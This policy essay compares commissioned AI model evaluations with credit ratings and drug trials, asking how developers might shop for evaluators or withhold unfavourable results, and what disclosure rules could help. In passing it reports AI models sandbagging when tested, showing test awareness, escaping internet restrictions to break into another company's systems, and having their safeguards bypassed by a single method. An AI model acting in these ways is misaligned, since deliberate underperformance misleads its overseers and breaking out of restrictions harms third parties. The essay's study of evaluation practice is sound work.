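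| Premise | Credit ratings | Commissioned AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Several assessors could judge the same thing | Fully | Partly: they often test different risks |
| The client sees the result first | Fully | Fully |
| The client can stop publication | Partly: agencies can publish unsolicited ratings but rarely do | Partly: it depends on the contract |
| Outsiders can't tell which assessors the client has engaged | Fully, for preliminary ratings | Partly: developers announce some engagements |
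| A severe assessor risks losing future work | Fully, mainly through fees | Partly: mainly through access |

A client that sees a result first and can stop its publication can withhold bad news, even without the other three conditions. Readers can't allow for this if they don't know about the engagement. Having several assessors also lets the client replace an unfavorable opinion with a better one, and the threat of lost work encourages assessors to give the client the results it wants.

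### Different tests and no common grade

Three agencies that review the same draft mortgage deal answer the same question, in letter grades that investors can compare. Evaluators of AI models often answer different questions, and their results have no common scale. For example, METR estimates a model's time horizon in hours, while Apollo Research has tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release. OpenAI reports that the model answered correctly, but that in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test.

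Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to a lack of technical standards, and adds that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI would try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify.

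Developers may also give evaluators different jobs. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work inside the company. Apollo is studying whether models could covertly work against their developers, METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire is studying the models' internal workings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. These jobs overlap to some extent, but OpenAI couldn't easily replace an unwelcome finding from Transluce with a more favourable one from Goodfire.

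When an issuer publishes the highest of five credit ratings, the published rating is inflated, but readers can infer that the other four were no higher. With AI evaluations, readers can infer almost nothing about an unpublished result on deception from a good result on hacking. They can't make up for the missing result by discounting the published ones.

However, a developer can make its published results look better with only one evaluator, by withholding the bad ones. In the earlier example of a bond with a true quality of 50, a client that asks one assessor and publishes only scores above 50 will publish an average score of 58, nearly as high as the average for a client that asks three and publishes the highest. Bond issuers can seldom withhold their only rating, because many investors won't buy an unrated bond. A developer can often release a model without publishing any outside evaluation.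 The shortage of interchangeable evaluators therefore weakens the comparison with rating shopping much more than it weakens the concern about selective release.

### Who sees a result first and who can stop it

An issuer sees a preliminary rating before investors do, and AI developers usually see evaluators' drafts before publication. This was true even of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies had no right to approve the report, but METR sent them a draft a week before it planned to publish.

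The power to stop publication varies much more. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under different terms. Anthropic could veto publication of the first review, which came out in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing their work.

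The second review came out 16 days later, as part of a project in which METR had much deeper access. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether they mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

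These newer terms protect METR's conclusions more than its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as the second review, says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A rating agency that an issuer drops normally publishes neither its grade nor its reasons. Readers of METR's assessment are therefore better off than bond investors, although these readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

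### Announced engagements and silent exits

Investors usually don't learn which agencies gave an issuer a preliminary rating. OpenAI, by contrast, named its four embedded assessors before they had reported. Apollo has said it will publish two reports, so readers will notice if those reports never appear. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly named METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

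But METR let each company withdraw silently from the *Frontier Risk Report* at any point before the company approved the use of its non-public information. Readers know that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed, but can't tell whether another company left, or whether it left because of what METR had found. METR offered this silent exit explicitly, whereas OpenAI's contract excerpts only suggested that one was possible.

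Hidden engagements are therefore still a good basis for comparison with preliminary ratings, but mainly for work that neither side has announced.

### Access as a substitute for fees

A rating agency loses fees when it loses a client. METR has no such fees at stake and doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it still depends on developers for access to unreleased models and internal records. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR says that its need for good working relationships influenced the silent exit option and made it less ready to challenge redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

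Leaving out a weak claim is often good editing. But if an evaluator leaves out weak claims only when they are unflattering to the developer, its report will be slightly too favorable, even if no developer asks for this. This is closer to rating catering than to rating shopping, although METR stands by its conclusions and describes nothing that amounts to reversing one.

An evaluator can have a conflict of interest without being paid, because a harsh report may lead to it losing future access. The arithmetic that explains when a paid agency inflates a rating can be applied here too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a harsh report would raise the chance of losing access by 20 percentage points, and that readers would discover a softened report 5% of the time. An evaluator that cared only about access and reputation would gain by softening the report if it valued access more than a quarter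 as much as its reputation. If the chance of discovery were 20%, it would have to value access more than its whole reputation. Discovery may be less likely than it is for ratings, because bonds visibly default, while safety assessments have no equally clear later test.

An evaluator's access is harder to guarantee than a rating agency's upfront fee, because the evaluator mainly wants access to models that don't exist yet. A contract covering several future models would help if the developer couldn't cancel it over an unfavourable report.

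There is little direct evidence that developers punish harsh evaluators, and one recent case suggests otherwise. In May, METR (2026) published its view that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support the conclusion it drew about the risks of automated research. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. But *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes Anthropic's earlier commitment to such access as a response to public and political pressure, so a developer under less pressure might have acted differently.

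Evaluators may also be harder to replace than rating agencies, although both fields have few assessors and depend on a small number of large clients. An issuer that drops one of the three big agencies can get much the same service from another, whereas a developer that dropped Apollo might struggle to find a similar evaluation of scheming. This gives specialist evaluators some bargaining power, which will shrink if more organisations learn to run the same tests.

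Some evaluators do charge, so fees still matter. *Key Institutional Considerations* argues that developers control the terms whether they invite an evaluator or pay for one. Other financial ties are possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but the criteria would need a separate rule for an evaluator that the company might buy.

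A developer can also limit what an evaluator finds by restricting its access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but makes the same complaint. Restricting access isn't selective release, but readers may mistake a narrow evaluation for a thorough one, so evaluators need to be able to describe the limits of their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo do so.

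### Testing without the developer's permission

Anyone with ordinary access can test a released model and publish the result, much as a rating agency can issue an unsolicited rating. Such ratings are rare for bonds, but *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products. A developer is therefore less able than a bond issuer to hide a fault that customers could find.

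Outsiders can't use this method to check unreleased versions, internal incidents or a developer's private evidence. During internal testing in 2026, for example, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that even they could not query the model involved. A researcher with only a customer's account would have learned much less.

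Testing a model without permission is also risky because the developer can close the researcher's account, whereas an issuer that dislikes an unsolicited rating can't withdraw its published financial statements. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) warns that people who probe models may lose access or face legal threats. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour, a legal protection for independent evaluators acting in the public interest.

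### When the developer fixes a fault

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model's safeguards fail. The developer retrains the model, it passes a second test by the same evaluator, and the system card reports only that second test. Parts of this are routine. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that British and American government testers have found problems that developers fixed before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication.

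A developer may change a model after a poor early evaluation, just as a bank may enlarge the layer of a deal that absorbs losses first after a disappointing preliminary rating. In both cases, the unfavourable opinion is about a version that nobody can buy. Leaving it out need not mislead customers about the product on sale, so it would be wrong to count every unpublished early finding as a hidden bad result.

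But a fix to an AI model is harder to check than a change to a deal. Investors can read in the deal's documents how thick the bottom layer is and calculate how much extra loss it can absorb. Readers of a system card have no similar way to check retraining, which may remove the behaviour that the evaluator tested but leave a closely related fault in place. An early version of a model may also stay in use inside the company, whereas a bank's rejected draft normally goes no further.

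Repeated testing can make a failed repair look successful. Suppose half of all repairs work, a repaired model always passes, and the test catches a remaining fault 80% of the time. If the developer gets one retest, about 17% of the models that pass still have the fault. If it can test the same version up to three times and report only a pass, the figure rises to about 33%. In this example, a reader who knew that the model had failed its first attempt would know that the repair hadn't worked.

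Readers therefore need to know what the fault was, how many retests followed, and whether the evaluator used new tests. METR's paired reviews of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 are a useful model because each has an appendix explaining how the two reviews differ (METR, 2026). METR did much the same when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research.

If a new test shows that a repair worked, omitting the original fault does little harm to a customer who only wants to know about the finished model. The omission becomes selective release when the developer uses the clean result to suggest that its training is reliable. If developers can leave out repaired faults, one that repaired ten serious faults in a model and one that found none could publish identical system cards. Omitting the fault is also harder to defend if the faulty version was already on sale. The developer may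 reasonably withhold the details until the fault is repaired, but it should then tell customers what they had been using.

### When publishing would help an attacker

In the other hard case, an evaluator finds a prompt that makes a model help with cyberattacks. Publishing the prompt would let criminals use it. Credit ratings have no real equivalent, because publishing a low grade may cost an issuer money but doesn't give anyone a way to cause harm.

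*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends openness by default but advises withholding dangerous test questions and methods of attack. It also advises keeping some ordinary test questions private, since developers could otherwise train models on the answers. Most of the withheld material concerns how the evaluator ran the test, so the evaluator can usually still publish the result. For example, OpenAI reports that UK AISI's experts found a single method of getting around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, which tells readers how badly the safeguards failed without showing them the prompt.

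One way to tell legitimate withholding from selection is to ask whether the developer would have withheld the same kind of information after a good result. A developer that announces when outside experts fail to break its safeguards is inconsistent if it keeps every successful attack secret, though it can withhold the method in both cases. It can justify delaying the announcement of a successful attack, but only until it has fixed the fault, because even a brief announcement may tell attackers where to look.

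It also matters who else gets the full result. ISED distinguishes between developers, trusted bodies such as governments, and the public. If an evaluator gives the public an outline and a government institute the details, someone other than the developer can judge whether the secrecy is reasonable. If only the developer has the details, outsiders can't tell whether they were withheld as a precaution or to avoid embarrassment.

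Commercial secrecy is harder to assess. Anthropic says it doesn't publish some safety information because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It said its redactions to METR's November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Withholding that information could serve safety if faster progress by rivals is dangerous, but it also protects Anthropic's business. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers might have reached a different conclusion from METR's if they had seen it.

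*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving developers a narrow right to redact sensitive information while the evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers whether a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo's terms with OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes them, similarly let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, but not of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. That condition will be hard to enforce when a finding is both confidential and unfavourable.

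Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI could therefore keep an awkward statement out of a report by declining to confirm it, unless Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

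## Rules that make the engagement itself public

Financial regulators have tried several times to make public which assessors an issuer consulted but did not use. Their rules differ mainly in who must disclose this and what triggers the duty.

| Rule | Who discloses | What triggers the duty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York agreements, 2008 | Moody's, S&P and Fitch | A bank submits a mortgage deal for initial review | Expired after 42 months |
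| SEC proposal, 2009 | The issuer | The issuer uses a rating to sell a registered security | Never adopted |
| EU duty, since 2009 | The rating agency | The agency gives an initial review or preliminary rating | In force, with new guidelines since 2022 |
| US due diligence rule, since 2015 | The issuer or underwriter | It obtains an outside review of the loans behind a rated deal | In force |

### New York's agreements with three agencies

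In the 2008 agreements that introduced fees for initial reviews, Moody's, S&P and Fitch also promised to disclose information about all securitisations submitted to them for initial review. According to the attorney general's press release, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Attorney General Cuomo Announces Landmark Reform Agreements* (2008), investors could then tell whether an issuer had sought a rating and decided not to use it.

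Asset Securitization Report's *Rating Agencies Enter Into Cooperation Agreement* describes a disclosure duty that covered only bonds backed by non-prime mortgages. The agencies had six months to implement it fully.

By then the market for those bonds had collapsed. Cuomo's successor, Eric Schneiderman, later began to examine whether the agencies had complied. CBS News' *N.Y. attorney general eyes credit ratings agencies* reports that the agencies said they had not been rating new mortgage securities, and that the agreements had already expired. An unnamed official said there seemed to have been little effort to monitor compliance. We can learn almost nothing from the agreements about whether disclosure deters shopping, because there was so little business to disclose.

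### The SEC's proposal on unused ratings

The SEC wanted issuers to make the disclosure so that investors could find it in a bond's documents instead of searching each agency's list. An issuer that used a rating to sell a registered security would have had to disclose every preliminary rating of the same class of securities from any other agency, as well as any final rating it had obtained but not used. Investors would have seen the grade as well as the agency's name.

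Besides oral indications, the definition of a preliminary rating included ratings that an underwriter or anyone else structuring the deal had obtained on the issuer's behalf. It applied even if the security had changed since the agency gave its opinion. A bank that strengthened a deal after a poor first opinion would still have had to disclose that opinion, though it could have explained the opinion's limits.

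But the proposal left out preliminary ratings from the agency that provided the final rating. The SEC feared that disclosing these would discourage useful discussion between agencies and issuers. If an agency had first suggested A and then settled on AAA, investors would have seen only the AAA. Griffin and colleagues found signs of this kind of upward adjustment in CDOs, so the proposal would have exposed some shopping but left much of the catering hidden.

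The rule would also have let an issuer collect three poor opinions, sell its bonds without a rating, and disclose nothing. This may not matter much for bonds, which are hard to sell unrated, but a similar exemption would seriously weaken a rule for AI models, which often need no published evaluation.

The SEC also asked whether issuers should disclose their contacts with rating agencies rather than the preliminary ratings themselves. It already had such a rule for roll-ups, in which a sponsor combines several partnerships into one business. The sponsor must disclose its contacts with any outside party that provides a report, opinion or appraisal on the deal.

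The SEC never adopted the proposal. Ronchetti (2017), in *Preliminary Credit Ratings and Contact Disclosure*, noted that it was not final eight years later, and the SEC's *Proposed Rule* page, updated in December 2025, still lists it as a proposal. The comment file contains 17 public comments and records of two meetings, one with Moody's and one with S&P.

### Moody's objections

Moody's (2009) called rating shopping harmful and agreed that investors may not know enough about the practice. It still opposed the rule, mainly because it thought issuers would get around it. Issuers could avoid agencies known for conservative methods, or present a deal as a hypothetical and say they had never sought a preliminary rating.

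Issuers probably would do this, but choosing an agency by reputation raises the rating less than choosing among actual opinions. In the earlier example of a bond with a true quality of 50, an issuer that sees five scores and publishes the highest gets 61.6 on average. Suppose half the variance in the agencies' errors comes from lasting differences in leniency, which the issuer knows, and the other half is specific to the deal. An issuer that hires only the most lenient agency then gets 58.2 on average. Investors who also know which agencies are lenient can correct for the inflation due to leniency, but not for the selection among opinions they don't know exist.

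Hypotheticals are a harder problem because an issuer can use them to get an opinion on something very close to its real deal. The SEC's definition would have covered some of them, since it included opinions on a deal's structure alone.

Moody's also warned that investors might misread a clean record, meaning one with no disclosed unused ratings. They might assume the issuer hadn't shopped, when it had shopped in a way the rule didn't cover. How much this matters depends on how many shoppers the rule misses. Suppose 40 of 100 issuers shop and the rule exposes 30 of them. Ten of the 70 issuers with clean records have shopped, so an investor who trusts a clean record is wrong about one time in seven. That is much better than the 40% chance of shopping before the rule. If the rule exposes only eight shoppers, 32 of the 92 issuers with clean records have shopped, or about 35%. Investors who trust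 those records have learned little and are more confident than they should be.

A third objection was that an unused rating doesn't prove ratings shopping. An issuer may prefer another agency because of its track record, its fees or its understanding of the industry. The unused rating may also rest on incomplete or outdated information, and investors could wrongly treat it as the more reliable one. This is a better reason to disclose the date and circumstances along with the grade than to disclose nothing, because an investor who knows about the unused rating can at least ask the issuer to explain it.

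Moody's was more persuasive about new and strict agencies. If an issuer must disclose a bad preliminary rating, it has less reason to approach an agency whose methods it doesn't know or expects to dislike. It may also avoid ordinary conversations about methods in case they trigger the duty to disclose. The SEC had raised the same worry about smaller agencies in its questions. Disclosure would help strict agencies by preventing issuers from dropping them unnoticed, but it wouldn't help an agency that no issuer approaches. A new AI evaluator could face the same difficulty.

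Instead of the rule, Moody's wanted issuers of securitisations to publish much more about the underlying loans. Any agency or investor could then form its own opinion, and an issuer would find it harder to suppress an unfavourable one. This remedy is sensible where outsiders lack only data. It would be harder to apply to AI, because an outsider can't test an unreleased model from a published description.

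Moody's had financial reasons both to support and to oppose the rule. It had reportedly lost commercial mortgage business after raising its standards, so exposing ratings shopping might have helped it. But in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, agencies earn more when contacts stay secret. These interests don't show whether Moody's predictions were right, and nobody could test those predictions in the United States because the SEC did not adopt the rule.

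### Europe's lists of preliminary ratings

The EU requires credit rating agencies to list on their websites every entity or debt instrument submitted to them for initial review or a preliminary rating, whether or not the issuer then hires them. The requirement dates from 2009 and at first covered only structured finance.

For years the lists were of little use. *Guidelines on Disclosure Requirements for Initial Reviews and Preliminary Ratings* (2021), a consultation paper from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the agencies, attributed this to the lack of any agreed definition, standard content or common timetable. Investors couldn't use the lists to check whether an issuer had shopped for ratings. More than a decade after the duty began, ESMA itself still couldn't measure how common shopping was, because each agency reported something different.

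The agencies' trade association, EACRA (2021), found similar problems when it reviewed the lists. Two of the three dominant agencies published their lists monthly and the third quarterly. One said it listed only cases where it hadn't gone on to publish a rating. Some entries gave names such as "BidCo" or "HoldCo", common labels for companies that buyers set up to carry out a takeover, so readers couldn't tell what business was involved.

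The final *Guidelines on Disclosure Requirements for Initial Reviews and Preliminary Ratings* (2022) cover only assessments that judge the creditworthiness of an existing or proposed issuer or debt instrument, use the agency's normal rating symbols, and indicate the public rating the agency would give if hired. Each entry in the agency's list gives the name, the type of asset, the date of the assessment and an identification code if one is available. The agency updates the list on the first Wednesday of every month and keeps each entry for five years.

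The entries don't include the preliminary rating. Some respondents to the consultation suggested adding it, but ESMA left the template unchanged. Investors can therefore learn that an agency looked at a bond, but not whether its opinion was worse than the published rating.

The disclosure may also come too late for investors. An agency can delay an entry for confidentiality reasons until 30 days after the end of the month in which another agency publishes a rating. In ESMA's example, an agency gives its initial review on 15 March and a competitor publishes a rating on 25 May. The first agency's entry need not appear until the first Wednesday of July, so an investor who buys the bond in May won't have seen it. If no other agency ever publishes a rating, the delay has no fixed end.

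ESMA's definition also excludes informal opinions that don't use a rating symbol, such as an agency telling an issuer "we'd be a bit more cautious than your other agency". The SEC's broader wording might have covered them. ESMA replaced "hypothetical" in its draft with "proposed" after respondents complained that the draft would cover services unrelated to ratings shopping.

Private ratings may be another way to avoid the duty. EACRA argued that they fall outside the EU regulation, and said that several of its members let an issuer publish a private rating later. If EACRA is right, an issuer could buy several private ratings and publish the one it liked best. EACRA also wanted to limit the lists to preliminary ratings that were already public, which would have left out those that investors can't otherwise see. ESMA did not accept that limit, but its final definition doesn't mention private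 ratings.

Agencies still maintain the lists. Capital Intelligence, a small agency, updated its *Initial Reviews and Preliminary Ratings* page in January 2026 and repeats ESMA's definition there. But an investor who wants to know which agencies looked at a bond has to check each agency's page separately, which a central list would avoid.

### Whether the European rules reduced shopping

The best available evidence concerns Europe's reforms as a whole, which included a requirement to obtain and disclose at least two ratings of each structured finance product. In *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025) studied the yields on 12,469 European securitisation tranches issued between 1998 and 2018.

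Before the reforms, but not after, investors treated complete agreement among the agencies as a warning sign, perhaps because they suspected catering. Signs of shopping persisted, particularly among tranches with fewer published ratings. That isn't surprising, because an issuer can satisfy a two-rating rule by getting ratings from five agencies and publishing the best two.

Karimov and colleagues leave open how much of the change came from regulation and how much from the financial crisis. Their study also can't isolate the effect of the lists, and its data end before ESMA's guidelines took effect in July 2022. It uses prices to infer what investors believed, but doesn't measure how often issuers dropped an agency. ESMA's 2022 report doesn't give that figure either.

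Ronchetti offers a theoretical reason for caution about such rules. In her model, a single agency gives a free preliminary rating, earns a fee only if the client then buys an official one, and cares about looking well informed. When contacts are secret, a discouraging preliminary rating does not hurt the agency's reputation, because investors never hear of the project. When contacts are public, investors see which projects the agency examined but ended up unrated, and they judge the agency partly on those. Discouraging ratings become less attractive to the agency, so it gives good ones more often. Fewer good projects stop at the preliminary stage, but more bad ones get funded.

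The model has only one agency, so it can't show the main benefit of disclosure, which is exposing a choice among several agencies. But the side effect it describes could also arise with AI evaluations. If an evaluator's public record showed many engagements without published results, other developers might see the evaluator as difficult to work with, and the evaluator might feel some pressure to produce findings that its clients would publish.

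### Outside reviews of securitised loans

The American due diligence rule requires publication of the findings as well as the fact of an engagement. Before a bank sells a mortgage securitisation, it may pay an outside firm to check a sample of the loans, for example to see whether borrowers' stated incomes are plausible. Cuomo's investigators had found that banks did not share some of this information with the rating agencies.

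Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an issuer or underwriter of asset-backed securities must publish the findings and conclusions of any third-party due diligence report it obtains. The SEC's Rule 15Ga-2, in force since June 2015, applies this requirement to deals that an officially recognised agency will rate, and the findings must be published at least five business days before the first sale. The reviewer must also certify its work to the agencies rating the deal, which publish the certificate.

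This is a stronger design than the other three. The duty begins when the bank obtains the report, so the bank can't avoid it by leaving the report out of its marketing. Two parties also describe the same work, which makes omissions easier to notice. The rule is weaker before a report exists. If a reviewer warns the bank by telephone that many loans look bad, and the bank ends the job or removes those loans from the pool, the published findings may show little sign of it. Nobody can tell from the filings alone how often that happens, so they are poor evidence of how well the rule works.

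### What AI laws reveal about engagements

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A general statement that outside experts took part might satisfy the last requirement. The public would then know that outside evaluators were involved, but not which ones, or whether any evaluator's findings were missing.

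The duty also depends on release, so the public might hear nothing about an evaluation of a model that the developer shelved. California's Office of Emergency Services may learn of such unpublished work, because it receives summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from models that developers use internally. A developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. This requirement helps readers when a finding is blacked out, but not when the developer never included it in the document.

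New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Hiring an evaluator triggers neither duty. An engagement with no published result could come to light if it involved such an incident, but a poor test score in a laboratory would not normally count as one.

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. People will then expect an audit from each of these developers and notice if one is missing. This resembles compulsory testing, where people can infer bad results from silence. But an audit requirement does not by itself reveal other evaluations the developer commissioned that year, or other auditors it approached before choosing one.

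In Europe, regulators are likely to see more than the public, which may get only a summary. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them and document the results, including any external adversarial testing, for the AI Office. Developers that sign the accompanying Code of Practice also send the AI Office a report on each such model. The report includes any available reports from independent external evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, and a justification if no such evaluator took part.

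A dropped evaluator's engagement could still go undisclosed. If its work ended before it wrote a report, there is no report to attach, and the developer can truthfully attach a later one from another evaluator. The AI Office could ask about earlier engagements, but it would need a reason to suspect they existed. None of the duties described here gives the public a list of every evaluator a developer engaged.

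### A minimal rule for AI evaluations

A short rule could fill this gap by requiring developers to publish one entry with six pieces of information for each outside evaluation.

| Field | What the developer would state | A problem it would address |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The organisation that did the work | Some developers mention outside tests without naming the tester |
| Dates | When access began, when work ended, and when the developer first saw results | An old result may appear only after an incident |
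| Model version | A fixed identifier, and whether customers can use that version | A test of an early snapshot may not describe the product |
| Scope | The risks and number of tests planned, with any later changes | One engagement may cover dozens of results |
| Outcome | Published in full, published with redactions, unpublished, or ended without a finding | An unpublished engagement may not mean a hidden result |
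| Reason for withholding | Security, commercial secrecy, a dispute over accuracy, a repaired fault, or another stated reason | Some withholding is legitimate |

When the duty to disclose an engagement begins matters more than exactly which details must be disclosed. If it began only when an evaluator delivered a report, a developer could avoid it by ending the work the day before. It should begin when the evaluator first gets access to a model or to non-public results under an agreement to assess it. That would cover an evaluation the developer abandoned after early results, but not talks about whether to work together.

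Confidentiality justifies some delay, since an entry could reveal an unannounced model, but ESMA's rule shows the danger of a delay with no fixed end. The entry could therefore appear when the model goes on sale or one year after the work begins, whichever comes first. The entry for a shelved model could use an arbitrary code as its identifier. If naming a risk would help an attacker, the public entry could give a broader category.

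The evaluator should have a right to confirm or correct the entry, whatever the contract says. Otherwise a developer could describe an unwelcome finding as inconclusive, and the evaluator might have to stay silent. The American due diligence rule provides a similar benefit by involving both the issuer and the reviewer. Voluntary standards such as AEF-1 could include this right before any law does.

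Apollo Research's February 2026 work on Claude Opus 4.6 would be easy to record under such a rule, as an engagement that ended without a formal assessment. METR let companies withdraw silently from its *Frontier Risk Report*, but this rule would require publicly listing any company that withdrew after giving METR access. Some companies might then refuse to take part, though probably fewer than if they had to publish the findings.

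### What the entries would show about scale

Suppose developers list 200 engagements in one year. Evaluators publish findings from 120, 20 end without a finding, and 60 produce findings that remain unpublished. Up to a third of the 180 engagements with findings could then involve selective release. The true share might be much lower, since developers could have good reasons for withholding all 60. Outsiders would still have an upper limit for the listed engagements, which they don't have now.

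Some patterns would be more revealing than the total. The clearest would be a developer leaving one evaluator's work on deception unpublished, then hiring a second evaluator to test the same version for deception and publishing that report. This is the closest AI equivalent of dropping a strict rating agency. It would also be suspicious if developers published far fewer reports from one evaluator than from others testing similar risks, although that evaluator might handle more sensitive material.

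The stated reasons would be less reliable, because a developer embarrassed by a finding can call it commercially sensitive. A regulator could check a random sample. If it read 20 of the 60 unpublished findings and judged 12 of them less favourable than what the developer had published about the same risk, then probably between 25 and 45 of the 60 would be less favourable. The regulator would still have to judge whether the developer had withheld each one because it was unfavourable or for a legitimate reason.

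The entries would miss everything a developer learns before the trigger. For example, a developer might informally ask three evaluators what they would expect to find in a model like its own, then engage the least worried. None of them would have had access to the model during those conversations, so only the one it engaged would appear in the entries. A broader trigger that covered such conversations would be very hard to enforce, and it might discourage developers from seeking advice, as Moody's feared would happen with rating agencies.

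These rules would also fail to reveal softened conclusions. If an evaluator toned down its report to keep its access, the data would show a successful engagement with a published result. The data would look the same if the developer had picked an evaluator with a reputation for leniency. If strict evaluators rarely appeared on the list, developers might be avoiding them, but those evaluators might also be busy, expensive or unwilling to accept the developers' terms.

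## Registers of commissioned assessments

Under the disclosure rule outlined above, the developer writes each entry and may already know the test result when it does so. With a register of commissioned assessments, the developer or the evaluator files an entry with the register's keeper before testing starts, so the result can't affect whether the entry exists.

A complete register would also show how many evaluations developers commissioned. Without one, a reader who finds 26 published evaluations can't tell whether developers commissioned 26 or 60. Drug regulators and food safety regulators both keep lists of this kind. Researchers have used the drug list to measure selective release directly. Researchers studying credit ratings could not do this because they didn't have the unpublished ratings.

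### Antidepressant trials and what doctors could read

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. The company states in advance how it will collect and analyse the data, and later submits the results, including the raw data. The company and journal editors separately decide what appears in medical journals.

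Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's verdicts on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with the trials' journal articles. They searched for an article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if they found none.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
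|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read all the articles would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful. By the FDA's own count, the success rate was 51%. In the 11 trials with misleading articles, the drug had not clearly beaten the placebo on the measure the company chose in advance. The articles emphasised a more favourable result instead, and nine of them omitted the original measure.

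The drugs also looked stronger in the journals than they were. Their average advantage over placebo, measured in standard deviations of patients' symptom scores, was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, or 32% higher. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%.

Unpublished trials explain only part of this. In the FDA's data, the average for trials that reached a journal is 0.37, so roughly 0.06 of the inflation came from unpublished trials and 0.04 from the way articles described the published ones. Fluoxetine, sold as Prozac, had no unpublished trials, yet its measured effect was 10% lower in the FDA's data than in the journals, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*.

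A list of trials alone would therefore have helped doctors less than one might expect. A doctor who knew about all 74 trials and assumed that the 23 unpublished ones had failed would have counted 48 successes, or 65%. That is well above the FDA's 51%, because the doctor would have believed the 11 misleading articles. To correct for those articles, doctors also needed the FDA's results.

The list also reached the public slowly. For the eight older drugs, the researchers relied on paper copies of FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. The median approval date was August 1996, so about half of these drugs had been on the market for more than 11 years when the comparison appeared. The study also covered only approved drugs, so it left out any that companies abandoned after bad trials. A register tied to product releases would similarly leave out shelved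 AI models.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies never submitted the missing articles or journals rejected them.

### Newer drugs and public registration

The American public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials.

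Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013 to see whether reporting had improved (*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, 2022). The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Of the 15 unsuccessful trials, seven had articles that agreed with the FDA, six had no article, and two appeared only in a combined analysis with a positive conclusion.

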